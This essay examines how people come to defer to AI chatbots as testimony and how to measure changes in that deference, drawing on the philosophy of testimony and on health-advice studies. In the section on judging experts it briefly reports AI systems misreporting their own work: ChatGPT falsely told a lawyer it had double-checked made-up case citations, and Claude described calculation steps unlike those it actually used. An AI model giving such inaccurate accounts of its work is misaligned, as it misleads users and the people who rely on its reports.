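# How people come to defer to AI systems as sources of testimony, and how to measure change in deference over time

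## Testimony, trust, reliance and deference

Deference to an AI system means accepting a claim because the system produced it, and giving that claim priority over one's own assessment. Philosophers have long studied deference between people as part of the theory of testimony, and psychologists have studied how people follow advice from machines. Chatbots have brought the two subjects together. ChatGPT, the best known chatbot, appeared in November 2022. By early 2026, 32% of adults said they had asked a chatbot about their health in the past year, according to *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the US health policy research organisation KFF.

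In one such case, Nora, who takes a tablet for high blood pressure every morning, hurts her back and buys a painkiller. She asks a chatbot whether she can take the two together. It answers yes, with a sentence about how the body handles each drug, and she takes both. Saying that Nora trusted the chatbot conflates several things that can occur separately.

### What Nora does with the answer

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone that something is so, in a way that can give the hearer a reason to believe it. Exact definitions differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains. C. A. J. Coady requires that the speaker offer the statement as evidence, have the relevant competence, and address people who need evidence on an open question. Critics reply that a person who is hopelessly unreliable about a subject still testifies about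 it, only badly. Jennifer Lackey holds that testimony on the speaker's side requires a reasonable intention to convey information, while on the hearer's side it is enough that the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying that information. Nora takes the answer as information, and one can describe what she does without settling whether a program can perform an act of communication at all.

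Trust is an attitude of confidence in a source under uncertainty. Reliance is the behaviour of using a source's output, whatever one's attitude to it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, take this distinction from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Many philosophers ask more of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* presents Annette Baier's view that only trust leaves one open to betrayal. A person who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed if it fails, but not betrayed. By that standard, Nora may be unable to trust a chatbot at all. Defining trust as confidence is more useful for studying AI users, because one can ask how confident Nora is without first deciding what sort of thing she is confident in.

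Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. If it is midnight, the pharmacy is closed and Nora's back is very painful, she may rely on the chatbot's answer and take both drugs even though she doubts it. Her brother may trust chatbots completely on medical matters but never have relied on one, because he has never asked one a medical question.

Deference concerns how Nora arrives at her belief. She defers if she believes the drugs are safe together because the chatbot answered yes, and lets that answer take priority over what she would have concluded herself. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for doctors, who defer when they give an AI recommendation more weight than their own assessment. Nora can defer without relying on the answer, if her back recovers and she never takes the painkiller. A pharmacist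 who types in the same question and gets the answer she already knew agrees with the chatbot without deferring to it. An observer who sees only the final choice can't tell the pharmacist from Nora, so many experiments record people's own views before giving them advice.

An epistemic authority is a source that is better placed than you to get the truth on some subject, or one that people treat that way. A warning about poison oak counts for more from a botanist who studies the plant than from a neighbour who knows a little about plants. A source can be an authority in one sense and not the other. The pharmacist down the road is better placed to answer Nora's question even if Nora never asks, while a horoscope column may have devoted readers without being well placed to get the truth. Writers sometimes switch between these senses. Lack and colleagues write that people do not usually treat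 calculators as epistemic authorities, since calculators lack expertise, judgement and responsibility, but later write that many people regularly grant a calculator epistemic authority. Both statements can be true only if "authority" means expertise in one and being relied upon in the other.

A person overrelies on a source when they follow it, it is wrong, and they could have done better without it. If the chatbot's answer was right, Nora did not overrely, however blindly she followed it. Nor did she overrely if the answer was wrong but her only alternative was a guess that would have come out the same way. She did overrely if the answer was wrong and, had she not asked, she would have read a clear warning on the leaflet in the box. Overreliance does not depend on the user's state of mind, so someone who follows a wrong answer with grave doubts may overrely as much as someone who believes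 every word.

### Handing over a task, and being persuaded

Nora also delegates a task to the chatbot when she has it draft an email to her landlord. She knows what she wants to say and reads the draft before sending it, so she doesn't have to take the chatbot's word for anything. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes the attitude behind this kind of delegation as "research this; I'll decide". A person who has an AI system collect arguments for and against a policy still makes up her own mind, unless she endorses the policy mainly because the system did.

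A user can easily move from reliance to deference, sometimes within one exchange. Guingrich and colleagues imagine a user who asks a chatbot for help wording a complaint to a romantic partner. The chatbot supplies the wording and adds that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner does not respect them, starts an argument, and makes later decisions about the relationship with that belief in mind. They call this "belief offloading". In its full form, the belief must last and continue to guide what the person does, so belief offloading is narrower than deference, which can be brief.

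Persuasion is harder to separate from deference, because in both cases the hearer ends up believing what the source said. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* gives an example. Melanie, a historian, meets Maggie, an ethicist who has spent most of her career on the moral case for vegetarianism. Melanie asks what Maggie thinks, without asking for her arguments, and comes to believe that eating meat is wrong because Maggie, the expert, says so. If Maggie had explained her arguments and Melanie had understood them and found them sound, Melanie would have been persuaded instead. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if the source were discredited. If Melanie learned that Maggie was a fraud, she would lose her reason for the belief if she had deferred, but not if she had been persuaded by an argument she understood.

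Psychologists use "persuasion" more broadly. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a standard model in which people change their attitudes either through careful thought about the content (the central route) or through superficial cues (the peripheral route). Only the central route contrasts clearly with deference, because a person persuaded by a confident tone may be deferring to whatever sounds confident.

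Chatbots complicate this because their answers often come with reasons. The answer Nora got included a sentence about how the body handles each drug. If she knows no pharmacology, she defers to the chatbot on that sentence just as she does on the "yes" before it. A detailed explanation can therefore leave the user as dependent on the source as a bare verdict would, although it may not feel that way to her.

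### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe how developers train one in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. The model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token, changes the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats this over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good enough. When Nora asks a question, the model treats it as the text so far and continues it token by token.

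Developers add to this basic process, usually by training the model further to make its answers more accurate and helpful. Some systems also search the web before answering. Many current models generate intermediate text, which companies call reasoning, before the final answer. Lack and colleagues accept that this text improves accuracy, because the final answer builds on it. But they cite studies in which it did not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer, so users who read it as a record of that process may be mistaken.

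*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains that models learn to produce language that is plausible in its context, and that a fluent response can still be factually wrong. For example, "you can take these together" and "you should not take these together" are equally fluent but give opposite advice. In early March 2023, the philosopher Richard Heersmink asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. It answered 1815, almost three centuries after Leonardo's death. By July, it answered 1502. Heersmink and colleagues stress that readers can catch such an error only if they already know something about the subject, and people mostly ask about what they don't know.

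That error belongs to an early generation of systems. More recent tests find that AI answers to medical questions are mostly right, but the remaining errors matter. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compared answers about 20 cancer drugs with expert fact sheets, and found a mean accuracy of 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Google's Gemini. These averages do not measure how dangerous the errors are. A physician-led evaluation by Draelos and colleagues (2026), which *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* summarises, put 222 patients' questions to four public chatbots. It classified between 5% and 13% of the responses as unsafe, depending on the chatbot, meaning that they could harm someone who acted on them. The evaluators were probing for failures, so everyday rates may be lower.

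A traditional search page would have given Nora a ranked list of documents, perhaps a health service page, a manufacturer's leaflet and a forum thread. She could have seen who wrote each one and noticed where they disagreed. A chatbot gives her one composed answer, in which any disagreement among the sources may have disappeared. It may mention sources without showing them. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, 31.9% of the relevant answers appealed in some way to research, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written-out web address. (The saved records may not preserve every link that users saw.)

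The contrast is weaker than it used to be, since search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see such a summary on Google click through to the linked source, and take it as a sign that people rely on the text instead of verifying it. That may partly explain the low rate, but we can't tell from a missing click what someone believed afterward or whether they looked elsewhere.

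### Four things that "more deference" could mean

Someone who says that people defer to AI more than they did a year ago could be describing at least four different changes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People may be taking more questions to the AI. Nora used to ask a chatbot about recipes and now asks about medicines too. The KFF figure of 32% measures this kind of use. It counts people who asked but doesn't record what they did with the answers. Satisfaction doesn't show this either. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but a person can find an answer helpful as a list of things to raise with her doctor.

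People may be giving each answer more weight, even if they ask no more often. Suppose Nora half remembers a warning about mixing her two drugs and asks a chatbot whether she can take them together. Last year a "yes" would have left her uneasy enough to skip the painkiller, but this year it convinces her to take it. Experimenters have formulas for measuring how much an answer changes a person's judgment.

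They may be checking less, whether by reading the leaflet, ringing the pharmacist, or asking the chatbot for its source. Biswas and Lin call checking "scrutiny" when it is visible in the conversation, meaning that the user's next message asks for support or disputes the answer. They found scrutiny in 28.7% of the replies that followed a checkable answer. They label the rest "accepting", which means only that the user went on without visible objection. If Nora silently read the leaflet and then asked about something else, her reply would count as accepting.

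Finally, people may be getting worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which is separate from how often they follow it. If an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, two users could each follow 80 of them with very different results. One might follow all 80 right answers and none of the wrong ones. The other might follow 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, as expected if she chose at random. Only the first user shows any ability to spot errors. In practice, the weight people give AI advice can also change independently of this ability. Lack and colleagues report from studies of clinicians that adding an explanation to AI advice changes how much weight clinicians give it, without necessarily making them better at distinguishing correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

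A small survey shows why combining these into one score would be awkward. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 (19.4%) had cross-checked what they read and 30 (48.4%) had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. These users therefore deferred more to chatbots than to the other sources if deference means not checking, but less if it means following the advice. With 63 people the percentages are rough, but the difficulty would remain in a larger sample.

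### Why deferring is often sensible

Growth in deference is not bad in itself. People can personally verify only a small part of what they need to know, and Nora would be foolish to trust her own hunch about drug interactions over a pharmacist's word. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that appeals to experts often justify a layperson's claim to know something. He concluded that the expert then has rational authority over the layperson, who loses some intellectual independence.

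The same reasoning can apply to a machine if it is reliable enough on the question at hand. Suppose Nora, working alone, answers 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines correctly, and a chatbot answers 95 correctly. If she defers every time, her mistakes fall from 40 to 5. If her errors and the chatbot's are unrelated, she would have been right on her own in about three of those five cases, and each of the three fits the definition of overreliance. So we should expect some overreliance even from a person who follows the best policy available to her. To show that Nora defers too much, we would need evidence that she could have identified the wrong answers, or that checking the chatbot's answers would have been worth the effort.

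*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of deference by why the user defers. In uninformed deference, the user accepts the output merely because that is the easiest thing to do. In informed deference, reliable signals make accepting it warranted, while in misinformed deference, misleading signals make accepting it look warranted. The paper regards misinformed deference as especially damaging because it can affect careful users. Nora might look for signs of reliability, find a confident reference to clinical research, and take the painkiller because of a study that does not exist.

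## What makes it reasonable to believe what one is told

Nora is in a town she has never visited and asks a passer-by how to reach the railway station. She believes his directions and sets off. Robin Hill, in a column for *Communications of the ACM*, uses much the same case to show how readily people count a passer-by's directions as knowledge. Few philosophers would say that Nora must check the man's record before believing him, but they disagree about what makes her belief reasonable, and this disagreement matters more when a chatbot gives the directions.

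### Evidence that the speaker is reliable

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that we believe reports because experience has shown us that they usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces the case for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. Reductionists argue that people lie and make mistakes, so the man's saying that the station is on the left does not guarantee that it is. In their view, testimony has no special status that would let Nora ignore that risk, so she needs independent evidence that the man is reliable.

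C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has enough of this evidence. Nora usually checks a report against a map, a timetable or something a teacher told her, and those are testimony too. If she set aside everything she had learned from others, she could test very few reports.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) suggests that reductionism may be less hopeless than it seems, though he does not set out to defend it. For example, a small child hears an adult mention the cat and sees the adult looking at it. From many such occasions, the child could learn that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know about.

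Fricker (1994) offers a different solution in *Against Gullibility*. She concedes that nobody can justify testimony as a whole without relying on testimony somewhere, but denies that anyone has to. Nora only has to justify believing this man about this station, and she may use everything else she knows to do so, including what other people taught her. Fricker calls this a local reduction. Nora needs to know, roughly, that if the man were to say the station is on the left, it would be on the left.

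A speaker's past accuracy is evidence that he can be trusted, but so are his circumstances and the subject. Fricker points out that we can trust a notoriously inaccurate person about what he had for breakfast, and should be wary of a generally reliable one on a matter in which she is emotionally involved. For example, if we ask a man on a street corner for directions to the station and he is carrying groceries, he probably lives nearby. Residents usually know where the station is, and he gains nothing by misleading a stranger.

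Fricker's advice requires hearers to assess speakers, and people may be bad at it. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) draws on psychological research on detecting deception and concludes that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. He therefore rejects Fricker's argument that hearers can get evidence about the speaker, though he accepts her argument that they need it. He doesn't conclude that testimony never gives knowledge, because people outside the laboratory have other ways of discovering lies. Fricker's position is also easier to defend in Nora's case than in a police interview, because Nora can work out that the man probably lives there without reading his face.

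### A right to believe by default

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, observed that small children believe nearly everything they are told and learn caution from experience. If people learned to trust others by collecting evidence, he argued, small children would be the most suspicious and would grow more trusting with age. Reid concluded that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them, and that this serves them well because people are also naturally disposed to tell the truth. Non-reductionists, who follow Reid, hold that Nora may believe the man unless she has a reason to doubt him.

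Fricker sets out the main argument for this view in order to attack it:

1. People can gain knowledge from testimony, and often do.
2. A hearer cannot, in general, get independent confirmation that a speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people could gain this knowledge only if they had a right to presume, without evidence, that speakers are trustworthy.
4. So they have that right.

She agrees that people gain knowledge this way, but denies that confirmation is generally unavailable, because a hearer can often get local confirmation.

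The philosopher Tyler Burge argued for the non-reductionist conclusion in a different way in *Content Preservation* (1993). His Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept anything she understands that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) examines the reasoning behind this principle. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, since only a being that reasons could produce one, and a rational source is a sign of truth. A listener may therefore accept the statement until something counts against it. Graham accepts the principle for the sake of argument but doubts that the nature of reason alone can support it, since speakers may be reliable only because of contingent facts about human social life.

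The obvious objection is that such a right excuses gullibility. Fricker argues that any competent speaker knows too much about how assertions can be false to believe them by default. Goldman gives the example of someone in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical claim. Whether you should believe it surely depends on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old.

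Non-reductionists can reply that the right is only a starting point, and that noticing the child's age cancels it. How much they concede depends on what it takes to cancel the right. If only strong evidence that the statement is false cancels it, the hearer is still gullible. If anything that raises a question about the speaker is enough, as in the most cautious version Fricker considers, then non-reductionists and local reductionists will agree about most ordinary conversations. Both would let Nora follow the man's directions, but would tell her to think again if she had just seen him get off the same bus with a suitcase and a guidebook. They still disagree about a source the hearer knows nothing about.

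### Lackey's demands on both sides

Jennifer Lackey thinks each camp has left out half of what matters. In one of her examples, Sam sees an alien drop what appears to be a diary in English. He reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the aliens exploring Earth, and he believes it. The statement is true and its author is reliable, but Sam has no idea whether these aliens keep honest diaries, write fiction, or use English words with other meanings. He also has no particular reason for doubt, so a default right to believe what one is told would entitle him to believe it. Lackey thinks his belief is nevertheless irrational, and that a hearer needs some positive reason to believe.

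Positive reasons for trusting a speaker are not enough to give the hearer knowledge. In another of Lackey's examples, Fred has excellent grounds for trusting Helen, who tells him that Pauline is an authority on wild birds. Pauline then tells him that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird. This is true, but Helen was wrong about Pauline, who is incompetent on the subject and believes the claim out of wishful thinking. Fred has reasoned well, but he still doesn't know that the claim is true. Lackey therefore requires both that the hearer have positive reasons and that the speaker's statement be reliable.

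Critics reply that small children learn from their parents without having such reasons. Lackey answers that non-reductionists face the same difficulty, because they require hearers to notice grounds for doubt, which children that young can't weigh either. The man on the corner satisfies both of Lackey's requirements if he knows the town. If he merely guessed correctly, Nora was sensible to believe him but did not learn from him where the station is.

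### The same question put to a chatbot

Suppose Nora asks a chatbot for directions instead. Its answer is intelligible and takes the form of a statement of fact, so Burge's principle may seem to apply. Assurance theorists, who think a hearer has a right to believe a speaker because the speaker takes responsibility for what he says, will doubt that a program can do that. But Graham explains that Burge ties entitlement to reliability in normal conditions. These are the conditions in which people's capacity to understand speech developed, both in evolution and in childhood, and until recently all the speakers in them were human.

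Graham adds that a hearer who leaves normal conditions without noticing keeps her entitlement. If Nora reads directions on a travel forum and thinks a resident wrote them, she may therefore be entitled to believe them even if a program did. She doesn't have this excuse when she opens a chatbot herself, because she knows that the source isn't a person, and we presume sincerity and competence only in people. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that a chatbot has neither, at least in the ordinary sense, because both require beliefs.

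A defender of the default could answer that people wrote the text the model learned from, that they mostly meant what they wrote, and that the model's answers inherit their reliability. Hill makes a related suggestion, that you can learn from a chatbot's response what a lot of people say on a topic. This is plausible for the capital of France, but less so where few people have written anything or where the model combines fragments into a claim that nobody ever made. We would have to test whether the answers inherit that reliability on a given subject, so the non-reductionist needs much the same evidence as the reductionist.

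Reductionists can explain more easily, in one respect, why it can be reasonable to believe an AI system, because a source doesn't need a mind for there to be evidence that it is reliable. Fricker doesn't count it as testimony when someone treats speakers as barometers, learning which sounds go with which facts, but a barometer can still give someone good reason to expect rain. Magnus himself is happy to believe a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock.

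Both of Lackey's examples have counterparts among chatbot users. A first-time user who knows nothing about chatbots is in Sam's position, even if the chatbot is excellent. A user is in Fred's position if they have read impressive test results and then ask about a subject on which the chatbot happens to be weak.

### How a novice can identify an expert

Users mostly ask about what they don't know, so they need evidence of reliability that they can use without knowing the subject. Goldman studied this problem for human experts. He defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people, and who can use that knowledge to answer new questions. A novice cannot test an expert's opinions against her own, because she has none that she trusts. Choosing whom to believe is hardest when two apparent experts disagree, as when a chatbot tells Nora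 that her two drugs are safe together and a pharmacist says they aren't. Goldman thinks that even if she doesn't know the experts' reasons for their opinions, she may have reasons to think that one of them is better informed, and he discusses five kinds of evidence she could use.

She can listen to their arguments. If she can't judge the premises, she can still notice that one side answers every objection while the other has no reply. Goldman trusts quickness and smoothness less, because a well-coached witness can fake them. Chatbots are quick and smooth on every subject, so Nora learns nothing from those signs. Asking for more support may not help either. Magnus recounts how a lawyer asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the court cases it had cited were real. It replied that it had double-checked, though it had no access to the legal databases, and a judge later fined him and a colleague for citing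 decisions that did not exist. A chatbot's account of its own reasoning can also be inaccurate. Schneider (2025), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, describes research in which Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, traced how a small model did a simple sum. The steps it found differed from those Claude gave when asked.

Nora can count how many other experts agree with a claim. Goldman uses probability to show why this can mislead her. Let H be the claim and X(H) be one adviser believing it. That belief should multiply Nora's odds on H by P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H). A second adviser's agreement, Y(H), should multiply her odds again by P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H). Suppose each adviser endorses the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and that Nora starts at even odds. One endorsement takes her to 80%, and an independent second one takes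 her to about 94%. But if the second adviser just repeats the first whether or not the claim is true, his ratio is 1 and she should stay at 80%.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that agreement between non-independent experts can have some value, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption. A disciple who chose his teacher carefully does seem to offer some evidence in the teacher's favour. This reasoning doesn't seem to apply when a user asks the same chatbot the same question twice, because the second run involves no such choice. Different companies' chatbots are more independent, but they may share errors if they learned from much of the same text. Disagreement is more useful, because if two runs contradict each other, the user knows that at least one is wrong.

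Nora can look at credentials, which Goldman treats as assessments by other experts. Test results are a similar kind of evidence for chatbots. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored at about the 88th percentile on the American law school admission test. When a person does well on an exam, we infer that they also know much that it didn't cover, because someone who can answer those questions has usually learned other things too. That inference is riskier for a program, whose strengths may be distributed differently. Tests on questions like the user's own are better evidence, so the physicians' evaluation by Draelos and colleagues, which used patients' questions, is closer to what she needs.

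Someone deciding whether to believe a claim can ask who has an interest in it. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot has no career to protect, but its developer has a product to sell. Schneider notes that a company's researchers may feel pressure not to publicise the product's defects, and that outsiders can't examine a closed model unless the company allows it. Independent evaluations should therefore count for more than the developer's own.

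Finally, she can consult past track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a novice has.

### What track record a user could have

Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes check whether an expert was right, because a claim she can't assess at one time may be obvious to her later. In his example, only astronomers can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed the fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

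Users can build up records of this sort for a chatbot by noticing that the cake rose, the spreadsheet formula gave the right total, and the station was past the church. Medical advice is harder to check. If Nora takes her two drugs together and feels fine, she has learned little about their safety, because a combination that harms one person in fifty leaves the other forty-nine feeling fine too.

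A user who relies on an AI system's track record needs to have checked many of its answers. If she checks 30 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10% (at that rate, 30 correct answers in a row would turn up about one time in twenty). To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, she would need about 300 correct answers in a row. The answers she checks must also resemble the ones she wants to rely on. Suppose she has checked 90 answers about cooking and found one error, and 10 about medicines and found three. Overall, 96% of the answers were correct, but that figure would be very misleading as a reason to believe the next answer about a medicine.

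The model a user relies on may also change. Magnus calls chatbots moving targets, because companies adjust them even between major updates. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that drew public ridicule, it may have improved generally, or its developer may have fixed only that answer. Schneider makes a more general argument, which she calls the challenge of diachronic justification. An update changes a system's parameters, and therefore the system itself, even if its name stays the same. Even if users had good grounds for relying on the earlier version, those grounds don't extend to the later one without further study, and ordinary users may not know that anything has changed. She adds that a chatbot's behaviour can shift within a single conversation, or through its memory of earlier ones.

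A test result applies to the version of an AI system that was tested. But people reasonably trust a newspaper after its staff has turned over, because they have evidence about how the paper chooses and corrects its stories. Similarly, if a developer's last ten versions had each done at least as well as the one before on independent tests of medical questions, that would be some evidence about the eleventh. It would be weaker evidence than a test of the eleventh itself, and someone would still have to run the tests, which few users could do themselves.

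Even an accurate source may not give knowledge. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) argues that generative AI is an unsafe source, so trusting it is not a route to knowledge. Philosophers usually call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false. If Nora got the right answer from a chatbot but would have got a wrong one had she worded her question slightly differently, she was lucky, and that seems a good reason to deny that she knows. The argument is weaker on subjects where the chatbot gives the right answer however she words the question, so safety, like accuracy, may have to be judged subject by subject.

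### Magnus on the strategies that fail

Magnus asks how a reader should decide whether to believe what a chatbot produces. He argues that five strategies people already use to judge claims they find online all work badly for chatbot output.

One way to justify believing what one is told is to rely on the speaker's authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it has only a model of discourse, with no separate grasp of the world that the discourse describes. He calls its output bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that it is produced without concern for truth. He considers a possible counterexample, a language model trained only on records of the board game Othello, which appears to have developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot's representation of any game would be mixed in with everything else people have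 written, including commentary on Shakespeare's *Othello*.

Another way to decide whether to believe someone is to judge by style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language and the substance together, but a language model can learn the language alone. Magnus allows that readers can also judge an answer by its content, but only to reject it. When he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure label in the philosophy of science, it named James, Popper and Lewis as the originators, and anyone could see from the thesis's name that this was wrong. A plausible answer deserves less credit than it would from a person, because a chatbot doesn't mark the difference between asserting and guessing.

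Calibration means testing a source on what you already know and, if it does well, trusting it on the rest. This works for people because another person's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where yours does. ChatGPT gave Magnus good answers about the much-discussed argument from inductive risk and bad ones about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. This pattern may be systematic, because users can most easily check subjects that many people have written about, and the model has had the most text to learn from on those same subjects. A chatbot would then seem more reliable in a user's tests than it is on subjects the user can't check.

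The last strategy, sampling, is to believe only what several sources agree on. Magnus objects that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one, and that anyone willing to check traditional sources too could have skipped the chatbot.

Magnus does not claim to have proved that nobody can trust a chatbot, and he notes that users could combine these methods or find others. His point about style seems right. His argument about authority is weaker, because a source can be reliable without any concern for truth. The shop's website has no such concern, but Magnus believes it because he has good reason to think its stock figures reflect what is in the warehouse. Independent tests could give similar support to a chatbot's answers on some subjects. His examples also come from the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Many chatbots can now search the web and show their sources, so users can sometimes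 read the sources themselves.

Magnus's objection to sampling overlooks how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find one. Nora half remembers a film about a lighthouse keeper and a stolen boat. Searching for it might take her an hour, but once a chatbot suggests a title, she can read the plot summary in a minute. A programmer can run the code a chatbot wrote and see whether it passes her tests. Both benefit from the chatbot without having to trust it. Magnus's argument is strongest when checking an answer requires the expertise the user was seeking. If Nora describes a pain and the chatbot names a condition, she can read about the condition to see whether it fits, but she won't learn whether other conditions fit better.

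### Epistemic vigilance

Philosophers ask when people ought to believe what they are told, while psychologists have studied how people protect themselves from being misled. In a 2010 paper, Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental mechanisms that provide this protection. They argued that communication could not have lasted in human evolution if listeners had no defence against false information. Some of these mechanisms assess the source, by tracking whether a speaker is competent and well disposed towards the listener. Others assess the content, by testing a claim against what the listener already believes. Vigilance is compatible with trust, just as people in a crowded street trust each other not to collide while still paying some attention to who is coming towards them.

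The mechanisms for judging a source have little evidence to use when the source is a chatbot. For example, a chatbot's pause before answering reflects computing time, not the doubt it may signal in a person, though Heersmink and colleagues observe that the pause can feel as if the system were thinking. Users can still check the content of an answer, but only as far as their own knowledge allows.

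If Michaelian is right, monitoring human speakers never worked much better than trusting them blindly, so people don't lose a reliable safeguard when they turn to chatbots. People mostly come to believe truths from one another because most speakers are honest most of the time and those caught lying suffer consequences. A chatbot faces no such consequences. Its accuracy depends on how its developer trained and tested it, which even an alert user can't observe in a conversation.

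*Caveat usor* (2023), one attempt to say what vigilance should then involve, describes one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether the thing she relies on is doing its job. It accepts that people can trust AI systems in this way but argues that they should never do so blindly, however well designed the systems are. Nora cannot question everything, and would gain little by trying. But she can decide when to check by how much harm a mistake would do, even without a suspicious tone or a shifty look to warn her. She can follow the chatbot's recipe without checking it, but read the leaflet before she takes the painkiller.

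## Whether a chatbot's answer counts as testimony

If Nora has good evidence that a chatbot is accurate about medicines, she has a reason to believe its answer about one. She could have the same sort of reason to believe a thermometer's reading. Some philosophers think that people can also give each other a different sort of reason, by taking responsibility for what they say. Much of the dispute over whether chatbots can give testimony is about whether their answers could ever provide this second sort of reason.

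### Taking responsibility for a claim

*Getting Told and Being Believed* (Moran, 2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. When a pharmacist tells Nora that her two drugs are safe together, the pharmacist openly takes responsibility for the truth of that claim. In Moran's view, taking this responsibility makes the pharmacist's words a reason to believe the claim, one different in kind from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this an assurance account of testimony.

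*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) develops a similar account from an ordinary case. A man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him that it is noon. If he gives her word no weight, she can reasonably feel slighted. If he had only overheard her telling someone else, she would have no such complaint. Hinchman explains the difference by treating telling as an invitation to trust, which the man turned down in the first case and never received in the second. He also doesn't slight her if he disbelieves her because he saw her bang her watch against a lamp post, since he then doubts the watch rather than her.

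Roughly, Hinchman thinks a speaker tells you something when she intends you to gain a reason to believe it by recognising that intention, and you do recognise it. This sounds circular, but promises seem to work in much the same way. If a friend promises to meet you at six, you may plan around it because you understand that she has promised, even if you have never checked how reliably she turns up. The reason is provisional, and you lose it if you learn that her train has been cancelled.

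In return, the speaker takes on part of the responsibility for the listener's belief. If someone challenges the man about the time, he can go back to the woman and expect her to justify what she told him. If she can't, she has misled him as well as being wrong. By contrast, a pharmacist who only leaves a journal article open on the counter has given Nora some evidence, and Nora is responsible for what she concludes from it.

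Taking responsibility for a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true, since a confident but ill-informed person can do so as readily as a pharmacist. Assurance accounts therefore don't remove the need to ask whether a speaker is reliable. They add that a competent, honest speaker gives the hearer something that a reliable thermometer doesn't.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that no machine can give this. Writers on AI ethics already worry about a "responsibility gap", which opens when a machine does harm and nobody can fairly take the blame. Sparrow and Flenady think that a similar gap opens when a machine produces a statement. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

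1. To give testimony, a speaker must stand behind her words, so that others can hold her to account for them.
2. Others can hold a speaker to account in this way only if the speaker is an agent capable of moral responsibility.
3. Machines are not capable of moral responsibility.
4. So machines cannot give testimony.
5. So a machine's output is no reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it.

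The first two steps come from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an action that creates commitments. Someone who claims that a coin is pure copper commits herself to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and she must defend the claim if asked. She also commits herself to acting in line with it. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't mean it, because he has no idea that he ought to grab his favourite toy and run. If asserting is an action, people can be responsible for doing it badly, as they can for driving badly.

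Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell. But the parrot has not made a claim that she could adopt and reason from. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like the parrot's squawk.

Their own argument for the third step is that we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine them feeling remorse, and that we tell remorse from irritation by a person's face, voice and body, which machines lack. They admit that this is controversial. However, the testimony gap follows from any account on which machines aren't responsible, and they quote several writers who argue on other grounds that machines aren't. A reader who thinks that some future system might be responsible could accept the rest of the argument and regard the gap as temporary.

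They add that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but can't stop when a light turns red. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so engineers could presumably build a system that does both. The argument then depends on their other point, that nobody could hold the system responsible if it failed to stop.

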